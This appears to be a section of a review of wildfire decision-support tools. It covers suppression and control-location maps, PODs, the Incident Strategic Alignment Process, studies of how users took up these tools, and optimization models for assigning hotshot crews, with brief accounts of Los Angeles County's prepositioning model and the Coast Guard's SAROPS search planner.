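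### Maps of where crews can stop a fire

The suppression difficulty index, one of the main maps, combines modeled fire behavior and terrain with how easily crews can reach a place, move through it and build a control line there (Beeton, Aldworth and colleagues, 2025, *The Diffusion of Risk Management Assistance for Wildland Fire Management*). It shows the commander how difficult and dangerous firefighting would be in different places.

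The map of potential control locations shows the commander how likely a fire is to stop at each place. A machine-learning model trained on where crews contained past fires estimates this likelihood from the expected fire behavior, the distance to roads, ridges and ground that can't burn, the difficulty of building a line, and the suppression difficulty index.

Potential Operational Delineations, or PODs, are planning zones that local fire managers and their partners draw before the fire season. At workshops, they use the other two maps and their own knowledge to divide the landscape into blocks whose edges follow roads, rivers, ridges and other features where crews have a good chance of stopping a fire. When a fire starts, the commander already has a network of boundaries that local people have agreed on. Buettner, Aldworth and colleagues report in *Innovation to support wildfire risk-based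 decision-making* (2025) that PODs are now used throughout the American West.

None of these tools searches for the best plan. The Colorado Forest Restoration Institute (2023), a research group at Colorado State University, describes how an operations chief used all three to draft a strategy for a group of Oregon fires in 2022. The chief then gave the draft to the safety officer, who checked it against two more maps from the dashboard. One showed the danger from snags (dead trees that can fall on crews), and the other showed how many hours it would take to get an injured firefighter to a hospital by ground.

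The three tools build on one another. The suppression difficulty index is an input to the map of control locations, and workshop participants use both maps to draw PODs. If old vegetation data make a ridge look easier to defend than it is, all three may contain the same mistake. Agreement among them should therefore reassure a commander less than agreement among three independent assessments would. Local people at the workshop have the best chance of catching the error.

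The model of control locations is also limited because crews can only contain a fire where they try to. If crews in a region have nearly always fought fires from roads, past fires provide little evidence about whether crews could contain one along its remote ridges.

The difficulty and control maps also assume fixed weather, which makes them simpler to produce and distribute. After rain, a map may still mark a slope as too difficult even though crews could work there safely. One team member told Beeton and colleagues that crews had sometimes succeeded "in places where the products would say we couldn't", probably because the weather or season had changed. A commander who relied on the map alone could miss a chance to put out a fire while it was small.

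### The Incident Strategic Alignment Process

Maps don't settle what to protect or how much danger to accept in protecting it. Management teams used to discuss these questions in their own ways, so in 2022 the Forest Service introduced a common method, the Incident Strategic Alignment Process. A facilitator leads the administrator and the management team through four subjects, often with partners such as county sheriffs or tribal representatives:

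1. **Critical values at risk.** The administrator identifies what is important enough to drive the strategy and perhaps to justify greater danger to crews.
2. **Strategy.** The management team works out how to protect those values.
3. **Risk to responders.** The group considers the danger that each action would create for crews.
4. **Probability of success.** The administrator defines success, and the group judges how likely the strategy is to achieve it.

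The team records the discussion in a spreadsheet and can return to it when conditions change. If the probability of success is low, the group usually reconsiders the strategy, unless the risks are low and the potential benefit is large.

These subjects correspond roughly to the parts of an optimization model. The values are the objective, the possible strategies are the decisions, and the acceptable risk to crews is a constraint. But people supply every part through discussion, and they consider only the strategies someone thinks of.

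The process assumes that people will rank what they want to protect, which was difficult on the Six Rivers Lightning Complex, a group of fires in northern California in 2023. Representatives of three tribes were reluctant to map or rank their cultural sites in large meetings, and one team member said that for the tribes "everything's important". An optimization model would have the same problem because it would need a weight for each site.

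### Why users called the probability of success subjective

The developers define the probability of success as the likelihood of achieving the strategy's objectives. The estimate should account for uncertainty about the fire, how many crews will be available, how much they can do, and whether the control lines will hold. It should also give more weight to the failures with the worst consequences.

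That is hard to estimate without a calculation. Suppose a plan depends on four sections of control line, each with a 90 percent chance of holding. If the sections fail independently, the chance that all four hold is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66 percent. If the same windstorm could breach several sections at once, the chance is between 66 and 90 percent. A group looking at the four sections on a map could easily settle on 90 percent. The group would also have to consider where each section might fail, since a breach toward a town is much worse than one toward empty wilderness.

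Researchers have methods for estimating whether a line will hold, but Buettner and colleagues say teams don't use them during fires. Instead, managers judge this from the maps and the weather forecast. *Implementing the Incident Strategic Alignment Process*, the Colorado Forest Restoration Institute's study of three 2023 fires in Colorado's San Juan National Forest, reports that some participants thought people could unintentionally bias the estimate toward a favored plan. One said it could be "swayed in the direction of whoever is driving the process". Many participants wanted to keep this step and get more training on it.

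The Mosca Fire, the smallest of the three, shows why personal judgment is still useful. After heavy rain, the administrators wanted to put the fire out directly, partly because they doubted that nearby communities would tolerate smoke all season. The maps showed dangerous snags and long evacuation times. The administrators and the management team invited the leaders of an elite firefighting team, known as a hotshot crew, who explained their tactics and said they could put the fire out. The group agreed to send the crew, and the fire stayed at 8 acres. The crew's leaders knew things that weren't on the maps, but they may also have been inclined to overrate their chances.

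Training may help people apply the definition, but it can't show whether their estimates are accurate. To check, teams could record a probability and a clear definition of success for every strategy, then see whether the strategies they rated at 70 percent succeeded about 70 percent of the time. If each person wrote down an estimate before the discussion, it would also be harder for one confident speaker to sway the group.

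### Interviews and surveys of users

The first evaluation covered the teams that traveled to fires. Schultz and colleagues interviewed 16 administrators in the summer of 2019, from about half of the 27 fires the teams had visited. Most said the teams had given them evidence for their decisions, but none indicated that it had changed how they responded to the fire. One called the visit "an insurance policy". The administrators valued the discussions and the advice of experienced colleagues, and about half liked being able to explain their reasoning openly to local partners.

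Some teams arrived after the administrator had published a decision in WFDSS, when it was difficult to change course. One administrator said "the timing could not have been worse", and a few felt second-guessed.

The 16 interviews are good evidence that the teams did not often change decisions, but they can't rule out occasional changes. If the teams changed one decision in 20, there would still be a 44 percent chance that none of 16 randomly chosen administrators had experienced a change. The administrators also had trouble remembering details of fires more than a year old.

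The Colorado Forest Restoration Institute's *Use of Risk Management Assistance on the 2022 Bear Trap Fire* (2023), a case study led by Niki von Hedemann, reports a similar result for the dashboard. The fire burned 38,225 acres in New Mexico. Managers had too few crews to stop it quickly, so they fell back to POD boundaries, and much of the final perimeter followed those boundaries. Managers said the tools had not changed their actions. The maps mostly matched experienced managers' "gut instincts", confirmed their plans and helped show where to check conditions on the ground. Managers also used the maps to justify their decisions in WFDSS, and one called the dashboard the most powerful briefing tool they had ever seen.

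"Confirmed" is hard to interpret for a tool like PODs, because local managers drew and checked the boundaries before the fire and so made part of the decision in advance. During the fire, the map would naturally agree with their plan because it was based on their own judgment. Interviews about decisions made during a fire may therefore underestimate the influence of PODs.

The match between the boundaries and the final perimeter is also weaker evidence than it looks, because crews tried to stop the fire at those boundaries and parts of the perimeter followed old burns, where there may have been less to burn. But users told Beeton and colleagues that seeing such matches increased their trust in the tools. A better test would count how often crews tried to hold a boundary and failed.

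Beeton and colleagues also surveyed people who had worked on fires in 2021. They received 94 usable responses, 58 of them complete, covering 69 fires. Most respondents found the tools accurate, easy to interpret and relevant to their decisions. They then interviewed 14 people about two fires in 2022, including six people from the Bear Trap Fire.

According to a summary of the survey by the Southwest Ecological Restoration Institutes, 87 percent of respondents used the tools for operations and long-term assessment, the highest share for any stage. Sixty-seven percent used them when re-evaluating or changing the course of action. This seems to conflict with the interviews, but a manager can consult a map while changing a plan for another reason, such as a shift in the wind. Only 10 percent used the tools in reviews after the fire, when they could have compared the maps with what happened.

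The survey can't show how many fire managers use the dashboard. The researchers helped design it with the program's leaders and recruited people through email lists and the leaders' contacts. They could not calculate a response rate, and people who liked the tools may have been more likely to reply.

### Fires where the strategy changed

The alignment process has been part of some clearer changes in strategy. To study the process, Buettner and colleagues observed meetings and interviewed 30 people from the San Juan fires, the Six Rivers Lightning Complex and the Elkhorn Fire in Idaho, all in 2023.

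On the Elkhorn Fire, the first management team began building a fuel break, a strip cleared of most flammable vegetation, to protect communities to the west. By the time a second team took over, the weather had eased. The Colorado Forest Restoration Institute reports that the new team and the administrators used the process to reconsider the strategy and stopped work on the break. One member said the values at risk no longer justified the danger to crews.

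The change on the Six Rivers fires was more unusual. The Colorado Forest Restoration Institute reports that after a rainstorm, the national forest, the management team and local tribal fire managers deliberately burned the land between the main fires, using POD boundaries to contain the flames. They wanted to restore fire with ecological benefits and cultural significance. Managers in that area would normally have put out whatever was still burning after the rain. Crews objected at first, so leaders held extra meetings to explain the plan, and some hotshot superintendents later told them they supported it.

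In both cases the weather had improved, so the managers might have changed their plans without the process. The researchers also chose fires where they could follow the coaches, and conditions there were favorable. Administrators or commanders had asked for coaching, there were enough staff, and fire activity was low enough to leave time for meetings. Most interviewees said extreme fires would not leave time for the discussion, and some suggested identifying critical values before the fire season.

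Even on these fires, the reasoning behind decisions often didn't reach the people carrying them out. Buettner and colleagues observed that frontline firefighters were unaware of the process. Some outside partners on the Six Rivers fires said decisions had changed after the meetings, without a clear record of why.

The Colorado Forest Restoration Institute's *Improving the Incident Strategic Alignment Process* (2024) recommends explaining the strategy at morning briefings and having one person hand over the records when teams change. It also recommends several trained facilitators on each team and continued in-person coaching. But by 2025 most of the coaching had ended, and teams had to learn the process themselves.

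### Barriers and facilitators in the 2026 review

In a 2026 review, Rapp and five colleagues looked for the same patterns across wildfire decision support tools. They included studies that asked fire practitioners how they used a specific tool in the field. A database search found 558 articles, of which 10 qualified, and the references led to three more. The reviewers added 14 reports from outside academic journals, for a total of 27 papers. Of these, 25 concern the United States, one Canada and one Australia.

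The review identifies five kinds of barriers to using the tools and six kinds of facilitators, or conditions that make use easier. Most of the barriers and facilitators form pairs that concern the same issue.

| Issue | As a barrier | As a facilitator |
|---|---|---|
| Communication and awareness | Local managers don't tell an arriving team how PODs could save it time | Officials know the tool before a fire starts |
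| Culture | Staff distrust models or expect the agency to drop the tool | Leaders clearly support the tool, and the public accepts a range of strategies |
| Landscape | Terrain, vegetation or past fires leave few safe options | None listed |
| Staff and money | Few people can run the software or keep the maps current | Teams have analysts and facilitators |
| Ease of use | Results are hard to interpret, or important data are missing | The layout and steps are clear |
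| Formal training | None listed | Staff can take courses, get coaching or shadow a skilled user |
| Relationships | None listed | Officials know and trust the specialist who produced the results |

The barriers can reinforce each other. If a forest has no one to update its PODs after a large fire, training alone would not solve the problem, because the boundaries become less accurate and managers who already distrusted them have more reason for distrust.

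The review can't show which barrier matters most, because interviews record what people believe helped or hindered them. At least 12 of its 27 papers also share an author with the review, and several cover the same programs or even the same fires, so repeated findings about leadership and training may partly reflect similar questions put to similar people.

### The pressure to suppress every fire

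A tool that compares strategies is useful only if officials are free to choose among them. Rapp and colleagues found that social and political pressure to put fires out quickly can leave managers little room to act on what a tool shows. A map might show that a ridge two miles back is a safer place to stop the fire, but an administrator who feels obliged to attack at the fire's edge can't use that information.

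One administrator told Schultz and colleagues how blame adds to this pressure. If a firefighter is hurt during an aggressive attack, people accept that the crew was doing its job, but if someone is hurt after the administrator has pulled crews back, "that's my fault because I chose to do this other action". Suppose a direct attack has a 4 percent chance of causing a serious injury and an indirect attack has a 2 percent chance. Administrators who are blamed only for injuries in indirect attacks would then face a 2 percent chance of blame with the safer strategy and none with the more dangerous one. A more accurate map of the danger to crews would not change that incentive.

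The pressure also favors short-term results. Putting out a fire protects nearby homes and watersheds now, but it can leave more vegetation to feed a later fire. One team member on the Bear Trap Fire said no tool showed the risk of having to put out the same fire every year for 20 years. The dashboard includes assessments of fire's benefits and harms for many areas, but the same team member said management teams rarely preferred them when deciding what to do.

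Official terms can also narrow the discussion. On the Elkhorn Fire, administrators and team members disagreed about what "full suppression" allowed, and some were uncomfortable using indirect tactics under that label. But the Bear Trap Fire was officially classified as full suppression and fought with indirect tactics, and managers carried out the ecological burning at Six Rivers under the same classification. The policy allowed more than some people thought, so clearer instructions from agency leaders could make the tools more useful without changing the software.

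But quick suppression is sometimes the right choice. One administrator said any local fire that escaped the first attack tended to burn until the end of the season. In such a place, a manager may reasonably decide on an aggressive attack without studying several alternatives, and low use of the tools there would not mean they had failed.

### The belief that a good fire manager needs no tool

Some potential users of the dashboard, the alignment process and WFDSS thought their own expertise made the tools unnecessary. This was partly about professional standing. A hotshot crew member on the San Juan fires told Buettner and colleagues that it was "a slap in the face" for an agency to spend years training people and then not trust their judgment. Others objected when people spoke about risk outside their own specialty. The Forest Service had also intended the visiting teams to strengthen administrators'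 role relative to incident commanders, which gave commanders another reason to be wary.

The critics' objections are reasonable when the maps are out of date or the crew can see an opportunity that the software missed. One administrator told Schultz and colleagues that a visiting team's evacuation data did not match conditions on the ground, and that the mismatch added to the risk. A crew member thought the alignment process encouraged indirect tactics because it spent so much time on what a fire might do weeks later.

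Experience helps less on an unfamiliar kind of fire, though. Some managers told Beeton and colleagues that they had turned to the tools because recent fires behaved differently from those they knew, while others distrusted the tools in those conditions. Both reactions were reasonable, because the map of control locations, like managers' experience, depends on past fires. An unprecedented fire makes both less reliable, so agreement between them should reassure a commander less than it would on an ordinary fire.

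One administrator described managers who rejected the large area the maps suggested and drew a smaller one from local knowledge. The result was often "yet another indirect line that will either get burned over or never used". One such failure doesn't show that the larger area was better, since the larger area might also have failed or allowed more land to burn. To settle the disagreement, agencies would need to record both proposals on many fires and compare how the lines performed.

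### Testing whether the tools improve decisions

Nearly all of this evidence concerns who used the tools, what they used them for and whether they liked them. Rapp and colleagues found that none of the 27 papers directly examined whether a tool improved decision quality, and most did not define what would make a tool successful. They warn that users' confidence is a poor measure of decision quality, because people can become more confident without making better decisions. The administrators who felt reassured by a visiting team may already have had sound plans, or may have become more confident in flawed ones.

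The gap results partly from how the reviewers chose their papers. They included only studies that used interviews, focus groups or open-ended surveys about tools in the field, and left out studies of information that was not part of a named tool. These criteria excluded the experiments on burn probabilities, but those experiments did not test the dashboard or the alignment process.

The reviewers propose checking decisions against the decision-makers' stated priorities. If an administrator ranks crew safety above cost but chooses a more dangerous strategy because it is cheaper, the decision is inconsistent. The test should require only that people decide more consistently with the tool than without it.

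Someone can choose consistently while relying on a wrong map, so the reviewers also suggest testing whether dashboard users can find the relevant facts, draw sound conclusions from them and anticipate unintended effects. To evaluate the alignment process, researchers could ask whether team members agree on what is threatened, or whether the commander can describe the administrator's point of view.

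Comparing real teams that do and don't use the process would be difficult, because the teams that adopt it may already communicate better. The reviewers point to an advanced course for future members of complex management teams as a more controlled setting. Students work in five to eight teams that go through identical simulated fires at the same time. The course already teaches everyone the alignment process, but researchers could give the dashboard to a random half of the teams and have judges score the decisions without knowing which teams had it. They would need to repeat this over several courses, since eight teams are too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The instructors would also have to include angry residents and worried politicians in the simulations, because a tool that works well in a quiet classroom may not influence an administrator under pressure to attack the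 fire.

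## Assigning crews to many wildfires at once

Maps and structured discussions help a management team fight one fire. In a busy summer, regional and national coordinators must divide scarce crews among dozens of fires, and a crew sent to one fire may be unavailable to the others for two weeks. Optimization suits this problem well because the coordinators often have hours to decide.

Hotshot crews, each with about 20 highly trained firefighters, are among the most sought after. *Examining dispatching practices for Interagency Hotshot Crews to reduce seasonal travel distance* (Belval, Calkin and colleagues, 2018) describes how coordinators assign the 105 to 120 crews that work each summer. The official policy is to send the closest suitable crew. Dispatchers fill requests as they arrive in quiet periods, but when crews are scarce, multi-agency coordinating groups may hold the requests and fill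 them together once or twice a day. Crews normally work for up to 14 days and then take at least two days off. In 2018 the researchers knew of no formal decision support system for making these assignments.

*Predictive and Prescriptive AI toward Optimizing Wildfire Suppression* (Boussioux, Jacquillat and colleagues, 2026) describes a current model for deciding which hotshot crews should work on which fires on each of the next 14 days. The model, which developed from Wachspress's MIT thesis, *Optimizing Wildfire Suppression*, accounts for travel, rest and how each fire's growth depends on the crews it gets. A coordinator can't know how many crews a fire will need on Thursday without first deciding how many to send on Tuesday, whereas a delivery company knows how many parcels each customer ordered before it plans its routes.

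### A network for each fire and each crew

The model describes a fire on day t by its state S<sub>t</sub>, which combines the area burned so far with the previous day's growth. If x<sub>t</sub> crews work on the fire that day, its next state is

S<sub>t+1</sub> = f(S<sub>t</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>).

The software turns this rule into a network. Each point is a possible state of the fire on a given day, and each link shows the fewest crews needed to get from one state to the next. A path through the network is a complete plan for the fire.

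Suppose fire A has burned 400 acres, 100 of them yesterday. Without a crew, it grows by as much as it did the day before, and one crew halves that growth. There are four possible plans for the next two days.

| Days with a crew | Growth on day 1 | Growth on day 2 | Final area | Acres saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 100 | 600 | 0 |
| Day 2 only | 100 | 50 | 550 | 50 |
| Day 1 only | 50 | 50 | 500 | 100 |
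| Both | 50 | 25 | 475 | 125 |

A crew that works only on day 1 saves twice as much as one that works only on day 2, because the day 1 crew also slows the fire's growth on day 2.

Each crew has its own network, which tracks where the crew is each day and whether it has rested. The links represent traveling, working and resting, and a path is a complete route for the crew. Constraints connect the two kinds of network. Each day, the crews' routes must bring at least as many crews to each fire as the fire's plan requires.

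A second fire, B, has burned 200 acres, 60 of them yesterday, and grows by the same rule. A crew would save 60 acres there by working on day 1, 30 by working on day 2, and 75 by working on both. If there is only one crew, the best plan is to send it to A on day 1 and B on day 2, which saves 130 acres. But if driving between the fires takes all day, the crew should stay at A for both days, which saves 125.

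### How column generation finds a plan

One of the real problems in the study has 71 crews and 113 fires, so no computer could list every combination of plans. Column generation starts with a few plans and adds promising ones step by step. (Each plan is a column in the table of numbers that defines the problem.) The software repeats four steps:

1. It finds the best combination of the fire plans and crew routes it has so far.
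2. From this combination, it calculates a price for a crew at each fire on each day, which measures how much the total loss would fall if one more crew were available there.
3. For each fire, it finds the plan with the lowest total of acres burned and crew prices. For each crew, it finds the route that collects the highest prices.
4. It adds any plan or route that could improve the combination, and stops when there are none.

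In the example with one crew and two nearby fires, the prices could settle at these values, in acres:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fire A | 70 | 27 |
| Fire B | 60 | 28 |

At these prices, the best plan for fire A uses the crew on day 1 only, saving 100 acres for a price of 70, a net gain of 30. Using it on both days would gain only 125 − 97 = 28. The best plan for fire B uses the crew on day 2 only, for a net gain of 2. The crew's best route goes from A to B and is worth 70 + 28 = 98, compared with 97 for staying at A. Both fire plans use the crew on the days its route sends it there, so the search can stop.

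Prices let the software plan for each fire and each crew separately, which makes a huge problem manageable. But the best combination in step 1 may include half of one plan and half of another. Boussioux and colleagues give the example of a fire that would cost 100 with ten crews on the first day, 200 with ten on the second, and 160 with five on each. Combining half of each ten-crew plan also uses five crews a day and appears to cost only 150, but nobody can carry out half a plan. The full algorithm therefore adds constraints that rule out impossible mixtures and splits the problem into cases until it finds a plan made of whole crews.

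On a laptop, the algorithm found plans for 20 large problems with total burned areas within 1.2 percent of the smallest possible. A simpler formulation found no usable plan within an hour for six of these problems, but it found slightly better plans than the new algorithm for ten of the other 14. The new algorithm is therefore mainly valuable for the largest problems.

### Why past fires make crews look ineffective

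The quality of the plans depends on the function f, which predicts how much a fire will grow with a given number of crews. Boussioux and colleagues estimated f from 8,336 fire-days between 2015 and 2024, leaving out 2019 because its data were inconsistent. Each fire-day covers one fire on one day and includes its size, recent growth, weather, terrain, vegetation and crews, as well as its growth by the next day.

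In an ordinary regression on these data, fires with more crews tend to grow more, probably because coordinators send more crews to dangerous fires. An optimizer that used this regression to predict the effect of adding crews would assign none to any fire.

Double machine learning is meant to correct for this. One model predicts a fire's growth from the conditions, without using the number of crews. Another predicts how many crews a fire in those conditions would usually get. A third model uses the errors of both to estimate whether fires that got more crews than usual also grew less than expected.

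Suppose fires on windy days usually grow by 1,000 acres and get ten crews, while fires on calm days grow by 100 acres and get two. The raw data make crews look harmful because the fires that grow most also get the most crews. Comparing fires in similar weather suggests instead that a crew saves 50 acres a day. One windy-day fire got 12 crews and grew by 900 acres, so two extra crews went with 100 fewer acres. One calm-day fire got a single crew and grew by 150 acres, so one fewer crew went with 50 more acres.

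In general, if g(X) is the expected growth in conditions X, m(X) is the usual number of crews, and h is the effect of departing from that number, the predicted growth with x crews is

g(X) + h(x − m(X), X).

This works only if the data include everything that influenced both the number of crews and the fire's growth. If a commander saw that a fire was about to cross a ridge and asked for help, but nothing in the data reflected the danger, the extra crews would still be associated with extra growth. Boussioux and colleagues acknowledge that some of this bias may remain.

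The researchers also built part of their result into the method. They required that predicted growth never increase when crews are added, so the downward curve they report could not have sloped upward. They averaged four versions of the model, but for each fire they left out any version in which crews made almost no difference. If two versions estimate that crews save nothing and the others estimate 40 and 60 acres, the average of all four is 25, but this method gives 50. In the version with the most data, crews had almost no estimated effect on 38 percent of fires. The researchers treat these results as a technical failure, which is plausible, but crews may have had little effect on some of those fires.

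When the researchers tested the models on fires from 2023 and 2024, the best model with crew numbers explained 28.6 percent of the variation in daily growth, while the corresponding model without them explained 29.5 percent. Crews may still affect growth, but the model's accuracy at predicting growth is not evidence that its estimate of their effect is correct.

### Acres saved in the simulations

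Boussioux and colleagues then planned crew assignments for the fires that burned in the contiguous United States in the summers of 2023 and 2024. They divided each summer into six two-week periods and compared optimization with four simple rules. All the rules also favored fires that crews could reach quickly. The table shows the estimated acres saved over both summers, compared with sending no crews.

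| Method | Crews stay in their region | Regions share crews |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 95,278 | 126,253 |
| Largest fires first | 106,905 | 123,974 |
| Closest fires first | 152,058 | 194,287 |
| Greatest next-day reduction per crew first | 170,135 | 226,200 |
| Optimization | 332,109 | 380,091 |

When regions shared crews, optimization saved 153,891 more acres than the best simple rule, a 68 percent improvement. When crews stayed in their own regions, optimization saved 95 percent more acres than that rule.

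Sharing crews raised the savings from optimization by 47,982 acres, or about 14 percent. It raised the savings from the best simple rule by 33 percent, so agencies could gain from sharing even without an optimizer. The researchers planned the eastern and western halves of the country separately for most periods to keep the problem manageable, so sharing crews nationwide might save somewhat more.

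The improvements are large relative to the small reduction in burned area that simple rules achieve. With no crews, the predicted burned area was about 12.3 million acres across all the periods. Optimization with shared crews reduced this by 3.1 percent, and the best simple rule reduced it by 1.8 percent, so about 1.3 percent less land burned under the optimized plans than under the rule. These percentages understate the effect on new burning because the totals include land that had burned before each period began. But the small reductions also suggest that, in this model, even well-placed crews do little to slow fires that have grown large.

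### Why the real gain could be different

The simulations did not compare optimization with coordinators' actual assignments. The researchers included the largest-fires rule because a fire's size was the best predictor of how many crews it had received. But when regions shared crews, this rule saved fewer acres than random assignment. Real coordinators also consider the weather, the terrain and what is at risk, so they may do much better than the rule.

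The researchers also used the same spread model to choose and grade the plans. Optimization tends to favor fires where the model overestimates what crews can do. Suppose a crew would really save 50 acres at either of two fires, but the model estimates 80 at one and 20 at the other. The optimizer sends the crew to the first fire and reports 80 acres saved, while random assignment averages 50. The reported gain of 30 acres is entirely a prediction error. Boussioux and colleagues note that optimization did at least as well as every rule in all 94 regional experiments, but a working optimizer should do that when the same model is used to grade its plans. Grading the plans with a separate spread model, built from different fires, would be a much stronger test.

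The plan's predicted savings also depend on how a crew is defined. Past records mix hotshots with other crews and support staff, so the researchers estimated that when a fire gets one more hotshot crew, 63 people usually arrive, about three times the size of the crew itself. The spread model gives each assigned crew the effect of 63 people, but the plan moves only the hotshots. If the other people can't follow them to a new fire, the plan will save less than predicted.

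### Acres, homes and lives

The objective in these experiments was to minimize the total area burned, so an acre of remote forest counted as much as an acre of suburb. If a crew could save either 500 acres of empty forest or 50 acres with 30 homes, the optimizer would assign it to the forest. Yet in a 2021 letter quoted in the paper, the Forest Service chief said the agency had to focus mainly on fires that threatened communities and infrastructure. The objective also counted all burning as a loss, although fire can benefit some land and the data included fires that managers were only monitoring or confining.

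The area a wildfire burns can be a poor measure of the damage it does. According to figures Boussioux and colleagues cite, the Palisades and Eaton fires in Los Angeles County in 2025 burned 37,469 acres, destroyed or damaged 18,315 structures, and killed 31 people. The area burned was less than a quarter of the area that optimization saved compared with the best simple rule.

The spread model also leaves out the kind of day on which such disasters happen, because the researchers removed every fire-day with more than 4,000 acres of growth before fitting it. They did this to limit the influence of extreme events and reporting errors. *The fastest-growing and most destructive fires in the US (2001 to 2020)* (2024), a study led by Jennifer Balch, examined fires that grew by more than 1,620 hectares (about 4,000 acres) in a day. These fires accounted for 78 percent of the structures destroyed.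 TIME reports that they made up only 2.7 percent of the fires in the study but caused 66 percent of the deaths.

Boussioux and colleagues say that users can change the objective to reflect communities, infrastructure or habitat. This is easy when every acre in a fire's path has the same value, but harder when values differ, because their spread model predicts only how many acres will burn, not which ones. If a fire has a town to its east and wilderness to its west, the model can't show whether the next 500 acres to burn include the town. That would require a map-based model such as FSPro, but one that also predicts how crews change the fire's path.

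### Planning without knowing the future

The optimizer had the times and places of all new fires for the next two weeks, the weather, and each fire's response to crews. Like Fire Program Analysis, it therefore assumed perfect knowledge. Boussioux and colleagues call their results a best case. They intend users to solve the problem again whenever new information arrives rather than follow a two-week plan to the end, but their experiments did not test this.

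Suppose a coordinator has one crew left. Sending it to today's fire would save 50 acres. There is a 30 percent chance that a new fire will start tomorrow, and holding the crew nearby would then save 300 acres.

| Way of deciding | Average acres saved |
|---|---|
| Always send the crew today | 50 |
| Hold the crew back because of the risk | 0.3 × 300 = 90 |
| Know whether the new fire will start | 0.3 × 300 + 0.7 × 50 = 125 |

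Good planning can raise the average from 50 to 90 acres, but gaining another 35 acres requires knowing the future. In a simulation that compares perfect foresight with a day-by-day rule, all 75 acres will count as a gain from optimization. The published results do not separate the gains from planning and foresight.

*Forecasting and decisions in the birth-death-suppression Markov model for wildfires* (2024) treats future ignitions as uncertain. In that model, the best plan assigns most of the firefighting effort to the first fires and reserves some for fires that may start later.

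Other models split decisions into two stages, before and after an uncertain event. *A two-stage stochastic approach for the asset protection problem during escaped wildfires* (2018) plans how to protect assets when the timing of a wind change is unknown. Protecting assets is closer to commanders' goal than minimizing acres burned. *Integrating Wildfire Risk into Robust Forest Management Optimization* (2026) chooses how to manage forests over 30 years, using a range of fire damage from the best to the worst plausible case. A similar method could make crew assignments less sensitive to an unexpected fire, though planners would have to avoid giving the worst case too much weight.

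All of these approaches require more computation. If each of ten fires may or may not start, there are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible futures, and a full plan needs a suitable response to each. Boussioux and colleagues assumed a single known future partly because their problem was already so complex.

### What fire agencies have tried

Griffith, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017) wrote that incident commanders still lacked effective software to recommend where to send crews as fires changed. Boussioux and colleagues had guidance from Forest Service researchers but do not report a trial with fire managers. They leave the question of what managers would need from a practical tool to future research.

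A much simpler model might be easier to adopt. Belval and colleagues accepted the requests that managers had decided to fill and optimized only which hotshot crew to send. Their model minimizes the miles each crew travels plus a penalty for the hours it has worked in the past 21 days. It needs no prediction of fire growth, and each calculation takes less than a second.

The researchers simulated the 2013, 2014 and 2015 seasons and compared the results with estimates of how far crews had traveled on their actual assignments. The model could substantially reduce travel while distributing work as evenly as the dispatchers had. Less driving could also make the work safer. Hotshot crews drove nearly 5.2 million miles in 2016, and vehicle accidents caused 17.6 percent of wildland firefighter deaths between 2006 and 2016. However, the simulations did not enforce the 14-day limit, and the simulated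 assignments for 2013 exceeded it more often than the real ones had.

This claim is more modest than a claim to save acres, but the evidence for it is stronger. The researchers compared the model with real decisions, and road distances are easier to estimate than a crew's effect on a fire. A central system would still take some control from regions, which often keep crews at home in case of new fires or take turns sending them elsewhere. Belval and colleagues suggest that software could start by letting dispatchers choose from a list of the highest-scoring crews.

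The Los Angeles County Fire Department has tried an optimizer in practice, though for a different decision. Each day the department decides where to place engines and staff for the next day, and whether to call in off-duty staff. *Optimizing Prepositioning of Equipment and Personnel for Los Angeles County Fire Department* (Brown, Koyak and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that recommends these placements within a daily budget.

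Its objective is the expected number of people evacuated. For each area, the model multiplies the chance of a fire by the expected burned area and the population density. If an area has a 10 percent chance of a fire that would burn 200 acres, with five people per acre, the result is 0.1 × 200 × 5 = 100 people. To keep the model from learning that "more forces lead to bigger fires", Brown and colleagues counted only the engines and staff in place before each fire started, not those that arrived after it escaped. This removes one cause of the bias that double machine learning tries to correct. But the department also strengthens its forces before dangerous days, so the model must still account for the weather.

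The researchers first tested the model on December 2017, when 29 wildfires broke out in the county. For December 6, it recommended spending $29,110, while the department had spent $267,000. The comparison is not quite fair, because the model could add engines only in areas where a fire-danger index passed a set threshold, and the department had also strengthened other areas. The model also tended not to call in captains, because its scoring formula did not count their leadership. Brown and colleagues call this omission a flaw.

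The department installed the model in May 2019, and its planners still made the final decisions. After the season, the department reviewed 13 fires that had burned more than five acres and concluded that the model recommended resources similar to those chosen by the department's usual methods "at a fraction of the cost". The department continued to use the model, and the researchers improved its primitive interface and its estimates of burned area.

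This is good evidence that a fire department can fit an optimizer into its daily work. The model used data the department already collected and gave planners a recommendation in about five minutes for a decision they already made every day. But the review compared recommended resources and costs, so it did not show that the model reduced evacuations or burned area, and 13 fires would be too few to tell.

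Brown and colleagues also report that the planners often came to anticipate the model's recommendations or closely match them. The planners may have learned from the model, or they may have been inclined to make similar choices anyway.

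## Search planning in the US Coast Guard

Search planners at sea do not know where the missing person is, whereas the hotshot model assumes that the planner knows where every fire will start. The US Coast Guard has used software to help plan such searches since 1974. Its current tool, the Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System (SAROPS), recommends where each aircraft and vessel should search. The Coast Guard uses it every day, according to *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), part of an exchange about an aircraft search described below.

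### Who runs the system

*Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System* (Kratzke, Stone and Frost, 2010) dates the system's entry into service to January 2007. *The Coast Guard is constantly refining its crucial drift calculations*, an article in the boating magazine Soundings, gives January 2006. The later date is more likely to be right, because Frost worked in the Coast Guard's Office of Search and Rescue, which manages the system. Kratzke and Stone worked for Metron, which built the parts of the system that map and plan searches.

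Watchstanders in the Coast Guard's command centers enter the facts of a case and prepare a search plan. The search and rescue mission coordinator, who is in charge of the case, approves the plan and can change it.

The predecessor of SAROPS had a smaller role. The U.S. Coast Guard's *SAR Program Info*, an older policy page, recommended it for cases in deeper water that could last more than 24 hours, if the time, place or type of object was uncertain. Planners could also use paper worksheets. By 2010, SAROPS was the only tool the Coast Guard used to plan maritime searches.

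The Coast Guard has recently been replacing version 2.5 of the software with a web version, 3.0. A service-wide notice, *ALCOAST 434/24* (U.S. Coast Guard, 2024), warned that version 2.5 would become unusable because it depended on obsolete mapping software. Staff began training on 3.0. In May 2025, the Coast Guard still authorized only version 2.5 for real searches but expected 3.0 to be fully operational between July and September (*ALCOAST 223/25*, 2025). It is unclear whether the switch happened on schedule.

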